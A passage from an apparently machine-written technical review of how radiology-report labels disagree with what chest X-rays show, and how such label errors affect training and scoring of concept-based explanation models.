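Researchers could settle whether XpertXAI's extractor is better by running both programs on the same radiologist-labeled reports and counting the errors. The three radiologists who set the reference labels for Li and colleagues averaged 135 seconds per report, so one radiologist could label 200 reports in about seven and a half hours. The sample would need extra reports that mention rare concepts, because cancer accounts for only 4% of the *CoRPA* dataset and a random sample of 200 would contain about eight cases.

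## Comparisons of what reports say with what images show

Even a label that matches the report exactly can be wrong about the X-ray. The radiologist may have left out a visible finding, or named one that nobody could recognise from that image alone. Researchers measure these mismatches by comparing labels from radiologists who see only the images with labels from other radiologists who see only the reports. Because people assign both sets of labels, the extraction errors of labelling software don't affect the result.

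### Paired readings of 500 examinations

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared report labels with image labels for CheXpert's 500 test examinations, and much of the later work builds on this comparison. Five board-certified radiologists labelled each image for 14 conditions without seeing the report or the patient's records, and their majority vote became the image label. One radiologist, who saw no images, labelled the reports from the Impression section alone. This radiologist could mark each condition positive, negative or uncertain, or leave it blank, which counted as negative. The researchers calculated each score twice, once counting every uncertain label as agreeing with the image label and once as disagreeing.

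Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) shows why the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. With uncertain labels counted as agreeing, the two readings matched on 384 of the 500 examinations, or 77%. But most patients had a negative label in both, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore only (0.768 − 0.647)/(1 − 0.647) = 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

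The table covers the eight labels that were positive on at least 50 images. Its counts are consistent with the more generous treatment of uncertain labels.

| Label | Kappa, lower to higher | On the image, not in the report | In the report, not on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 0.737 | 53 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.511 to 0.613 | 11 | 65 |
| Edema | 0.335 to 0.492 | 26 | 49 |
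| Lung opacity | 0.401 to 0.405 | 100 | 50 |
| Atelectasis | −0.014 to 0.457 | 75 | 31 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.290 to 0.344 | 101 | 15 |
| No Finding | 0.292 | 38 | 40 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | −0.053 to 0.097 | 223 | 5 |

The average kappa was between 0.312 and 0.430, which is low for labels that researchers treat as correct answers.

The type of mismatch also differed by finding. The image readers saw 151 enlarged hearts, and the report labels missed 101 of them. For effusion, the report labels missed only 11 of 104, but they were positive for 65 patients in whom the image readers saw no fluid. With these labels as ground truth, an explanation would often get no credit for citing an enlarged heart that the image readers saw, and it could get credit for citing an effusion that they did not see.

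### Why the two readings differ

A board-certified radiologist reviewed the images, full reports and both sets of labels to explain the disagreements. Jain and colleagues link the missing mentions of enlarged hearts partly to intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays and the radiologist may not mention the heart again unless something important has changed. In one of their examples, the Impression describes a faint opacity at the base of the left lung but does not mention the enlarged heart.

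*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) had already reported the same pattern in 1,000 chest X-ray examinations, most of them abnormal. Readers who labelled the images marked 121 enlarged hearts, while those who labelled the reports marked only 37. Two experts reviewed selected disagreements and attributed the overwhelming majority to findings that called for no action, such as devices, unchanged abnormalities and spinal arthritis in elderly patients.

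Earlier X-rays have the opposite effect on the labels. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the Impression begins "decreased pulmonary edema". The radiologist had seen worse edema on an earlier X-ray and recognised what remained, but the image readers, who had only the new X-ray, saw none. Phrases such as "trace residual" effusion led to similar disagreements. Like those readers, a model that receives a single image has no earlier X-ray for comparison.

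Knowing about the patient's illness also changes which word the radiologist chooses. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared report labels with image labels for 650 examinations from Cambridge University Hospitals. Of the 148 positive report labels for consolidation, 93 had no positive image label. Consolidation means that material such as pus, fluid or blood has filled the air spaces, whereas "lung opacity" describes any pale area. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever can choose the narrower term, but someone with only the image may write only "opacity". A yes/no comparison then counts a disagreement on both labels, even though both readers saw the same patch.

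The radiologist may also have seen a second view of the chest. Rafferty and Rajan point out that most labelling software assigns labels to a whole examination, so a frontal X-ray can be labelled with a finding visible only in the side view.

Some of the mismatch comes from how the researchers read the reports. Jain and colleagues' report reader had only the Impression, and in one case the radiologist had recorded an enlarged heart under Findings but had not repeated it. Fytas and colleagues measured the size of this problem on 735 MIMIC-CXR examinations by labelling the two sections separately. Kappa between Findings and Impression averaged only 0.31 over four conditions, although the same radiologist had written both sections. Reading the Findings helped a little, but agreement with the images stayed low:

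| Finding | Kappa, images and Findings | Kappa, images and Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lung opacity | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Atelectasis | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Consolidation | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In Jain and colleagues' study, the labelling instructions added another artificial difference between the report and image labels. The report reader marked only the most specific condition, so when a report described edema, the reader left the broader label "lung opacity" blank, and the blank counted as a no. The image readers marked every label independently. Jain and colleagues suggest that this explains the 223 disagreements over enlarged cardiomediastinum, the broader label above cardiomegaly. But at most 65 reports had a positive label for cardiomegaly, so the instruction can account for no more than 65 of the 223. Without the two broad labels, the average kappa rises to between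 0.36 and 0.49, which is still modest.

Some of the remaining disagreements come from borderline findings and mistakes. One Impression mentions a "possible small right pleural effusion" that the reviewing radiologist judged borderline on a second look. In another case, the radiologist who wrote the report missed an effusion.

*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), a study of knee scans, suggests that differences over borderline findings can matter more than omissions. It compared two substitutes for expert labels, one taken from reports and the other from a model that reads the images. The image model tended to do better on findings that reports often left out, but the association across 12 findings was weak (correlation 0.54, p = 0.08). The image model had its largest advantage on effusion, which radiologists mentioned in 88% of reports. They often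 reported no effusion where the expert readers saw one, probably because the two groups required different amounts of fluid to call it an effusion.

### Predicting the image labels from the report

Jain and colleagues also tried to correct the labels, having noticed that what a report mentions gives clues to what it leaves out. For instance, when a report was labeled positive for atelectasis, the odds that the image showed a support device were 0.28 times what they were otherwise. They attribute this to patients with devices often being in intensive care, where radiologists focus on more urgent changes than atelectasis.

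Their system, VisualCheXbert, learns such patterns in four steps:

1. An image network learns to predict the 14 conditions from CheXpert's X-rays.
2. The researchers run this network on the MIMIC-CXR images and record a probability for each condition.
3. A language model learns to predict those probabilities from the Impression alone.
4. For each condition, a logistic regression fitted to the radiologists' image labels converts the language model's 14 outputs into a yes or no.

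VisualCheXbert labels what the image probably shows, using only the report text. Its average F1 against the image labels was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeller, a gain of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.17). It also scored 0.12 to 0.21 higher than the radiologist who had read the reports, depending on how uncertain labels were treated.

Jain and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression directly to the CheXpert labeller's output. That alone raised the average F1 to 0.65, so most of this gain did not need the image network or the new language model. Enlarged cardiomediastinum, the label most exposed to the instruction about specific conditions, contributed nearly half of VisualCheXbert's average improvement. Cardiomegaly improved by 0.16, but effusion, edema and support devices barely changed.

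Repaired labels would also be an odd standard for explanations. VisualCheXbert can mark "enlarged heart" for a patient whose report never mentions the heart, because the rest of the text resembles reports on patients with large hearts. No clinician could verify that label by reading the report, and the same is true of the negative labels that RadPRISM's researchers filled in. VisualCheXbert was also trained to predict an image network's outputs, so a model whose explanation matches the label may only share that network's mistakes.

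### How far image readers agree with one another

Radiologists also often disagree with each other about the same X-ray, although the comparisons so far have treated the image labels as the truth. In the Cambridge study, two consultant radiologists labelled the images without clinical history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between positive and negative more heavily than one between positive and uncertain.

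The consultants agreed closely when labelling the reports, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.94 for four common findings. On the images, kappa was 0.67 for effusion, 0.42 for lung opacity and 0.15 for atelectasis. Report labels are therefore highly reproducible, but this is weak evidence that they match the image. For consolidation, the consultants' report labels had a kappa of 0.94 with each other and about 0.22 with the final image labels.

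Results were more favorable for effusion and lung opacity, with kappa between the report labels and the final image labels at about 0.55 and 0.42, respectively. By this measure, the reports agreed with the image labels almost as well as one image reader agreed with another, so much of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of reading X-rays rather than from anything specific to reports.

Across 12 conditions, 469 of the 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the reports, where "negative" appears to include findings the radiologist did not mention. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the images.

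Readers can agree much more after discussion. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites a study in which consensus on chest X-rays rose from 41.8% after the first independent readings to 96.8% after adjudication, in which experts resolve their disagreements. A single clinician's reading of the image is therefore a weaker check than the phrase "clinician-verified" suggests, particularly for a finding such as atelectasis.

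### How often reports leave out a visible finding

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), a group led from Columbia University, directly counted findings that radiology reports omitted. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, they selected 332 CheXpert X-rays, balanced by age, sex and whether the report mentioned an effusion. Four radiologists enrolled, but the researchers kept only the two who had contributed more than five annotations. These two rated each finding on a five-point scale from definitely absent to definitely present, with access to clinical notes and other chest views. The researchers then checked the Findings and Impression sections of the report for any mention of each finding.

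The omission rate is the share of findings seen on the image that the report does not mention. The last column covers only reports that do not mention the finding, and gives the share for which the readers saw it on the image. The intervals are calculated from the counts with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

| Finding | Omission rate | 95% interval | Seen on the image when the report is silent |
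|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 7% to 18% | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 27% to 51% | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 28% to 61% | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The cardiomegaly rate is based on 14 omissions, so the true figure could plausibly be under a third or over a half. The researchers also counted a finding as present if either reader rated it at least "probably present". This rule includes many doubtful cases, which a reporting radiologist is presumably most likely to leave out. Requiring both readers to agree might have given lower omission rates.

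When a report did not mention the heart's size, the readers saw no enlargement (cardiomegaly) about 93% of the time. Treating an omission as a "no" is therefore usually right for any one patient in this sample, but it misses almost half of the enlarged hearts. Effusion has the opposite pattern, partly because the researchers deliberately included many patients with effusions.

The omitted cases may also differ from the reported ones. In a separate set of 500 CheXpert examinations with image labels from radiologists, Kobayashi and colleagues compared X-rays whose reports mentioned cardiomegaly with those whose reports left it out, and found a statistical difference between the two groups of images. They found no such difference for atelectasis or effusion. If radiologists mostly leave out mild enlargement, training and evaluation with report labels would target a narrower concept than "enlarged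 heart", closer to a heart large enough for a radiologist to mention.

### When reports and images agree well

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, found almost perfect agreement between labels from reports and radiologists' readings of the images. They took 1,344 frontal X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and labelled each only as normal or abnormal. Software labelled the reports, a person compared each label with the report's Impression, and a radiologist resolved the discrepancies, which led to 26 corrections. The corrected labels matched the consensus of three radiologists who read the images on 98.36% of the X-rays (kappa 0.9673). Before the corrections, agreement was 96.95%.

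Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about brain scans in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*. They considered reports alone very accurate for labelling a scan normal or abnormal, but had several caveats about finer labels. Their team of four neuroradiologists needed more than six months and over 1,000 reports to settle the categories of abnormality and the rules for applying them.

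Reports and images agree better on a broad label such as "abnormal" because many disagreements about specific findings do not change it. If the report mentions consolidation and the image reader sees only an opacity, both still count as "abnormal". If the radiologist mentions an effusion but leaves out the enlarged heart, the examination is still labeled abnormal. An omission changes the label only when the report mentions no other abnormality.

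The definition of "abnormal" matters as much as its breadth. Tang and colleagues counted patients whose only findings were medical devices or healed rib fractures as normal, so some findings that radiologists often leave out of reports did not count as abnormal. Olatunji and colleagues' image readers recorded devices and changes due to age. They called 728 of the 1,000 examinations abnormal, the report readers called 683 abnormal, and the two groups disagreed about 433. They therefore agreed on 56.7% of examinations, compared with 58.3% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about −0.04. The published F1 of 0.69 is that high only because abnormal examinations were so common. Jain and colleagues' "No Finding" label, another broad category, had a kappa of only 0.292.

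Tang and colleagues' result is good evidence that reports can separate clearly normal chests from clearly abnormal ones, but it gives little support to labels for individual concepts. Among XpertXAI's concepts, it is mainly relevant to "Unremarkable". It cannot show whether "mass" or "nodule" was the right reason for calling a chest abnormal.

The results in *Deep transfer learning to quantify pleural effusion severity in chest X-rays* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) are more relevant because they concern a specific finding. The researchers used keyword rules to sort MIMIC-CXR reports into no, small, moderate or large effusion. On 200 random X-rays, the rules' labels differed from a radiologist's reading of the reports in 6.5% of cases. They differed from doctors' grading of the images in 11.0%, mainly over whether an effusion was small or moderate.

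These two figures place the report-image mismatch between 4.5% and 17.5%. They give only a range because an extraction error can happen to match the image. Even 17.5% is encouraging for a four-way scale. But Huang and colleagues included only reports with an explicit phrase such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pleural effusion", so their sample could not contain reports that failed to mention an effusion. Their result suggests that a radiologist's clear statement about fluid usually fits the image. This is compatible with Kobayashi and colleagues finding fluid in a fifth of the cases where the radiologist did not mention it.

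### Intensive-care films and standard frontal films

The high omission rates for cardiomegaly may not apply to the X-rays used for ClinicXAI, which were taken in the standard back-to-front view. Intensive-care patients usually have bedside X-rays with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A reader without the clinical context might therefore mark an enlarged heart that the reporting radiologist had discounted. Patients who can stand for a standard X-ray are also less likely to have had one the day before, so the radiologist has less reason to omit a finding because it is already known.

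ClinicXAI's software also searches the Findings section, where a radiologist is more likely to mention heart size. Reports that don't mention the heart would be much less of a problem in a collection such as BRAX, where most images have an explicit negative label for cardiomegaly.

These are reasons to expect lower rates, but they are not measurements. Kobayashi and colleagues read both sections of the reports and still found that they did not mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts. They acknowledge that omissions may depend on the view and on whether the patient is in intensive care, but their published rates pool all the patients.

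There is even less evidence on the concepts that matter most for lung cancer. "Lung lesion" was too rare in Jain and colleagues' sample for them to calculate a kappa. The report labels missed two lesions that the image readers saw, and included 12 that the image readers did not see. A radiologist who already knew of a tumour from a CT scan might describe it on an X-ray where others could not find it. For "mass" and "nodule", labels for barely visible findings may therefore be a bigger problem than omissions. ClinicXAI and XpertXAI both use an irregular hilum to explain cancer diagnoses, but Jain and colleagues and Fytas and colleagues used the 14 CheXpert labels, which do not include it.

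## What wrong and missing labels do to training and to scores

Errors in the labels limit the score that even a completely correct explanation can get. For a given concept, let *p* be the share of images that show it, *s* the chance that a shown concept gets a yes label, and *f* the chance that an absent one does. If an explanation names the concept exactly when the image shows it, its measured scores are

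precision = *s*,

recall = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the concept is "enlarged heart" and there are 1,000 images, with *p* = 0.2, *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05. Then 200 images show an enlarged heart, and 120 of them are labeled yes. Another 40 of the 800 images of normal hearts are also labeled yes. An explanation that names the concept for exactly those 200 enlarged hearts makes no mistakes, but against the labels its precision is 120/200 = 0.60, its recall is 120/160 = 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

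A model that copies radiologists' reporting habits scores higher. Suppose radiologists mention the 120 largest hearts but leave out 80 mildly enlarged ones, and the 40 normal hearts wrongly labeled as enlarged share a visible feature that a model can learn. A model that learns both patterns would match the labels better than one that classifies every heart correctly.

| What the model names | Precision against labels | Recall against labels | F1 against labels | F1 against images |
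|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 enlarged hearts | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Only the 120 largest | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The 120 largest and the 40 normal hearts with a yes label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The model with the perfect score is wrong about 120 patients.

The limits can be even lower on real data. Based on Jain and colleagues' counts for CheXpert's test examinations, an explanation that agreed with the image readers on every patient would have an F1 against the report labels of 0.46 for enlarged hearts and 0.71 for effusions. A model that scored well above those figures would have to be predicting something about the reports that differs from what the readers saw in the images.

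The same error rates do more harm to rare concepts. If only 20 of the 1,000 images show a nodule, the labels report a nodule in 12 of those 20 and in 49 of the other 980. The recall of a correct explanation then falls to 12/61, or 0.20, and its F1 falls to 0.30. In practice *f* may be smaller for a rare finding, but most of the yes labels are true only if *f* is very small.

Label errors can also reverse a comparison between two models. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) give an example using everyday photographs with errors in 40% of the labels. One classifier scored 46.5% to another's 45.9% on the faulty labels, but 65.8% to the other's 69.9% on the correct ones. They recommend that people first recheck the images whose labels get the lowest probability from a trained model, and leave ambiguous images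 until later. In simulations, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as rechecking images at random. It would probably work less well on habitual omissions, because a model trained on reports that leave out mild enlargement would not give those missing labels a low probability.

### Random errors in training labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how label errors affect the training of concept bottleneck models. They used photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes/no concepts such as "grey back", and a second collection covering 50 kinds of animal. In their main experiments, they flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, then trained the concept predictor and a linear species predictor separately.

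| Labels flipped | Birds: attributes correct | Birds: species correct | Birds: species correct after a person fixes every attribute | Animals: kind correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

In the bird data, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% left the model almost useless. The attribute scores make the damage look milder than it was, because an accuracy of 85.4% across 112 attributes still means about 16 mistakes per bird, compared with four for the model trained on clean labels.

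The mistakes were also concentrated in a few attributes. Park and colleagues call an attribute susceptible if it lost more accuracy than the average, and about 23% of attributes did. At 40% noise, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible attributes and 98.6% on the others. This gap matters more than the 23%, because some attributes must lose more than the average whenever losses are uneven. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

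Rarity may explain part of this. If 20 of 1,000 images show an attribute and a tenth of all labels flip, the data will contain 18 correct positive labels and 98 false ones. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that noise obscures rare but informative concepts.

Interventions showed that the noise had also damaged the species predictor. Even with every attribute corrected, the model trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, which is worse than the clean model without any corrections. The remaining mistakes must come from the way the predictor combines the attributes. For one sparrow, Park and colleagues found that informative attributes had lost much of their weight at this noise level, while irrelevant ones had gained weight. A faithful explanation of that model would have to list the irrelevant attributes.

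Training the two predictors jointly preserved accuracy much better but harmed the explanations more. At 40% noise, the joint models identified 50.1% of the birds and 81.7% of the animals but got only about 57% of the attributes right in each collection. Predictions this accurate from attribute scores this poor suggest leakage. A developer who checked only the predictions would prefer joint training, even though its concept scores barely corresponded to the concepts they were named after.

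One of the two remedies Park and colleagues propose is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network weights that can change slightly without doing much harm. It added 3.9 points of accuracy on the birds at 20% noise, but it also added 4.7 points with no noise, so it seems to improve training in general rather than address bad labels specifically.

The other remedy is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about. At 20% noise, correcting five concepts chosen at random raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. With both remedies and ten corrections, accuracy reached 85.1%, but at 40% noise the same combination reached only 12.4%. For X-rays, the corrections also have to come from someone who can read the image.

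### Omissions that depend on the patient

Unlike random flips, omissions in radiology reports can only turn a yes into a no. If 20 of 1,000 images show a finding and radiologists leave out a tenth of those, 18 true yes labels remain and there are no false ones. At the same error rate, omissions therefore damage the labels for a rare concept much less than random flips do.

Omissions are easier for a model to learn than random label flips. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random flip, so with enough data a model can average the flips out. But when omissions depend on severity or on intensive care, a model can use visible clues, such as the size of the heart and the tubes around it, to predict whether a radiologist would mention the heart. More data makes it better at this. Even if the diagnosis depends on the resulting score, an explanation that calls the score "enlarged heart" misdescribes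 what the model detected.

The test labels differ as well. Park and colleagues must have tested their models on unflipped labels, since no model could be right about most attributes 98.6% of the time if 40% of the test labels were wrong at random. With report-derived labels, the test set has the same kinds of omissions as the training set, so learning those omissions raises a model's score.

Park and colleagues also tested errors that spread between neighbouring attributes, errors within groups such as wing colours, and errors that occurred only when the species label was also wrong. None of these is a one-sided omission. Their test of attribute labels that ChatGPT wrote for each species comes closer to a systematic error. Those labels had a similarity of only 21.8% to the human ones, yet a model trained on them identified 68.5% of the birds, a loss of 5.8 points, or about a third of the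 loss from 10% random flips. The loss was probably small because ChatGPT labelled species rather than photographs, so its mistakes were the same for every bird of a species and the model could learn them. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept names are right.

Kobayashi and colleagues found signs of the same problem in models that write radiology reports. They trained three such models further to imitate radiologists' reports from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For every model on both datasets, the wording moved closer to the radiologists', but the model detected fewer of the effusions, enlarged hearts and collapsed areas of lung recorded in the reports. On CheXpert, the word-overlap score of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, rose from 0.165 to 0.267, while the share of these findings it detected fell from 82% to 66%.

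Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the missed findings to omissions in the training reports. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The test counted only findings that the reports mentioned, so a model that imitated the reports perfectly would have missed none of them.

### Two references with the same findings

The score of a prose explanation can also depend on the style of the radiologist's report. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports in up to 12 ways without changing the clinical findings. Some rewrites condensed the normal findings, and others merged anatomical details or replaced phrases with near synonyms. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged 89.4% clinically equivalent and another 9.4% different only in minor ways.

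The researchers then scored reports written by nine AI models for X-rays from four collections against both versions of the reference. In one case, the model missed a granuloma (a small scar-like nodule) but correctly found nothing else wrong with the lining of the lungs. Its report's GREEN score, which is computed by a language model, was 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a version that summarised the normal findings more briefly.

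Style also changed which model ranked first. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third by RadCliQ-v1, a widely used score. After the rewrite that condensed normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. CheXOne was significantly better in six of the 12 kinds of rewrite and Libra in two, and the other four were ties.

Part of the reason is that the models word their reports differently. On one collection, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma in 0.7%. Merging "heart" and "mediastinal" into that single word in the references raised MedVersa's score by 0.07 and lowered MedGemma's by 0.13, although the models' reports stayed the same.

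The rewrites affected comparisons based on yes/no labels much less. When Jeong and colleagues also compared the reports using CheXbert labels for five findings, the rewrites rarely changed the ranking significantly. This is a good argument for scoring explanations against concept labels instead of raw text, though it applies less clearly to a phrase search like ClinicXAI's, which can miss a synonym. Because the rewrites kept the abnormal findings, the study does not show how scores change when a radiologist leaves one out.

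Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each model against several equivalent references and publishing how much the results vary.

### Findings that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can also leave out a finding, and whoever scores it has to decide how to interpret the omission. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, studied this with two models. One takes an X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings, some of which it may leave out. The other, the checker, receives the checklist and one sentence from a report, such as "No pleural effusion", but not the X-ray, and determines whether the checklist supports the sentence.

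The researchers trained the checklist model by rewarding it whenever the checker's verdict agreed with the report-derived label. They tested it on pairs of X-rays whose labels matched on 11 findings and differed only on the finding named in the sentence. They measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a checklist that ignored the image would score zero.

On patients not used in training, the score rose by 12.6 points when measured by a simple rule that compared the checklist with the sentence, by 11.8 points when measured by MedGemma, and by 6.6 points when measured by the checker that had supplied the rewards. Neither the rule nor MedGemma was used in training.

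Vosoughi and colleagues then gave the checkers the same saved checklists in another format, with the findings in a fixed order and every missing finding marked "absent". The table gives the measured gain from training on 237 pairs used during development.

| Checker | Gain with findings left out | Gain with "absent" entered |
|---|---|---|
| Checker used in training | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| MedGemma | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |

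Neither change is statistically clear alone, but the 6.2-point difference between them is (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). On the held-out patients, the difference was 7.7 points. Most of the difference came from the added absences, not from the fixed order.

The checkers differed widely in how they treated findings missing from the checklist. When a finding was missing, eight checkers accepted correct sentences saying it was absent at rates from 1% to 97%, depending on the checker. Entering "absent" in the checklist raised the rate to at least 97% for all but one checker, but those checkers also accepted about 90% or more of the incorrect sentences saying a finding was absent when the report-derived label was positive. Penalising the checklist model for leaving findings out made it list all 12 every time, but the researchers detected no improvement in how well the checklists separated the paired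 X-rays.

Concept explanations are also ambiguous about the concepts they leave out. XpertXAI displays two of its 17 concepts, and each of the other 15 may be absent from the image, present but unused by the model, or used but ranked third or lower. Only the first of these is a claim about the patient that a label can check.

### Treating an unmentioned finding as unknown

The most direct response to omissions is to stop treating an unmentioned finding as absent. *Boosting the rule-out accuracy of deep disease detection using class weight modifiers* (2019) made an early attempt at this by giving missing mentions different weights in training depending on the finding. It also reports that 6% of 150 X-rays labelled normal or without findings showed an abnormality. In the report-grading tool *CLEAR*, radiologists record whether a report mentions a condition separately from whether the condition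 is likely to be present.

Positive-unlabelled learning gives this idea a mathematical form. It treats a mentioned finding as present and an unmentioned one as unknown. The standard version assumes that omission is random within a finding, so that every image showing it has the same chance *c* of a mention. For an X-ray *x*,

P(mentioned | *x*) = *c* × P(present | *x*).

A model trained to predict mentions will then give scores that are too low by a factor of *c*, but it will still rank the X-rays correctly for that finding.

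A model trained on these labels may not rank the findings correctly within one X-ray. Suppose radiologists mention 60% of enlarged hearts and 90% of effusions. A heart that is certainly enlarged gets a score of 0.60, while an effusion with a probability of 70% gets 0.63. An explanation that shows the highest-scoring finding would name the effusion. Dividing each score by the rate at which radiologists mention that finding, *c*, gives 1.00 for the enlarged heart and 0.70 for the effusion, which restores the correct order.

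Kobayashi and colleagues applied the same assumption to report-writing models. Their method shows a model two versions of a report, one that mentions a finding and one that leaves it out, and trains the model to prefer the right version for the X-ray. Ordinary training prefers the version without the finding whenever the radiologist did not mention it. To correct for this, let α be the share of images that show the finding, and let *L* be the average penalty if the version without the finding were always the right answer. Over all images,

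*L*(all) = α*L*(present) + (1 − α)*L*(absent),

so the part that belongs to images without the finding is

(1 − α)*L*(absent) = *L*(all) − α*L*(present).

The right-hand side does not require knowing which unmentioned cases are truly negative. *L*(all) comes from the whole collection. If omission is random, the reported cases are a fair sample of all cases where the finding is present, so they give *L*(present). α must be estimated separately.

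The correction worked when the researchers made its assumption true by randomly deleting mentions from CheXpert examinations with known findings. With 30% of the mentions of enlarged hearts deleted, the ordinarily trained model found 68% of enlarged hearts and the corrected one found 78%. For effusions, the figures were 73% and 76%. The researchers had given the correction the true α, 0.5. When they supplied 0.4 instead, in a test with 20% of effusion mentions deleted, the benefit disappeared.

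On real omissions, the corrected model found more of the atelectasis cases that radiologists had left out, but it did no better than ordinary training for enlarged hearts. Enlarged heart was the only finding whose omitted cases had differed detectably from the reported ones, though the comparison for effusion had included only 20 omitted cases and could easily have missed a difference.

Kobayashi and colleagues had already relaxed the assumption by giving each subtype, such as "small left pleural effusion", its own omission rate. This helps if radiologists omit small effusions more often than large ones, but not if they omit the same small effusion more often in intensive care than elsewhere.

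The method also assumes that every reported finding is actually present (*f* = 0 in the notation above). In a check of the training data, a radiologist reviewed 20 edited reports whose originals recorded the target finding, and judged 14 clearly correct. In the review notes, the radiologist attributed the problems to overstated certainty in the original reports. If the method accepts the radiologists' negatives, it also leaves in place explicit negatives that expert readers dispute, such as those for knee effusions in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*.

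The same reasoning can adjust a score. If omission is random and there are no false yes labels, an explanation's true precision is its measured precision divided by *c*. For the correct explanation at the start of this section, that gives 0.60/0.60 = 1.00. For the model that names only the 120 largest hearts, it gives 1.00/0.60 = 1.67, which is impossible for a proportion, so the omissions were not random. A model that copied the omissions less closely might get an adjusted precision of 0.95, which would look reasonable but be wrong. To check whether the adjustment is valid, radiologists would have to read a sample of the images whose reports do not mention the concept, and see whether the model names it as often in the omitted cases as in the reported ones.

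## Experiments that test which concepts a model uses

Researchers can test which concepts a model used by changing something and observing the output, or by rebuilding the output from the explanation and checking whether it matches. Few of these experiments also scored the explanations against human concept labels. In those that did, explanations that agreed better with the labels were not reliably more faithful.

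### Changing a concept's value

The intervention that Koh and colleagues introduced is the simplest test for a concept bottleneck model. If the explanation for "suspected cancer" is "mass", the tester sets the "mass" score to 0 and runs the diagnosis predictor again. If the diagnosis changes, it depended on that score. If it stays the same, either the predictor didn't use "mass" or another concept was enough to keep the diagnosis the same. XpertXAI's developers could do this for every displayed concept on their 3,590 test X-rays and count how often the diagnosis changes, without using labels from reports.

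Intervention experiments usually replace wrong concept values with true ones and report how much the accuracy of the final prediction rises. This measures whether an expert's corrections would help, rather than which concepts the model uses. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) added a control that is more informative about faithfulness. Their benchmark contains cartoon robots of two types, told apart by body parts such as the shape of the feet. Because the researchers wrote the rule that links parts to types, they knew every correct concept label. They then replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no.

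In the invented cancer model, this control would change the "mass" score from 0.9 to 1. The answer about the mass would still be yes, but the probability of cancer would rise from 75% to 80%. If such replacements greatly reduce accuracy, the model relied on something in its concept scores besides the yes-or-no answers.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received interventions. Both halves use the same 12 concepts. The left half uses correct training labels, and the right half uses training labels from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text.

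| Model | Correct labels: own answers | Correct labels: true values | CLIP labels: own answers | CLIP labels: true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CEM | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| ProbCBM | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| ECBM | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

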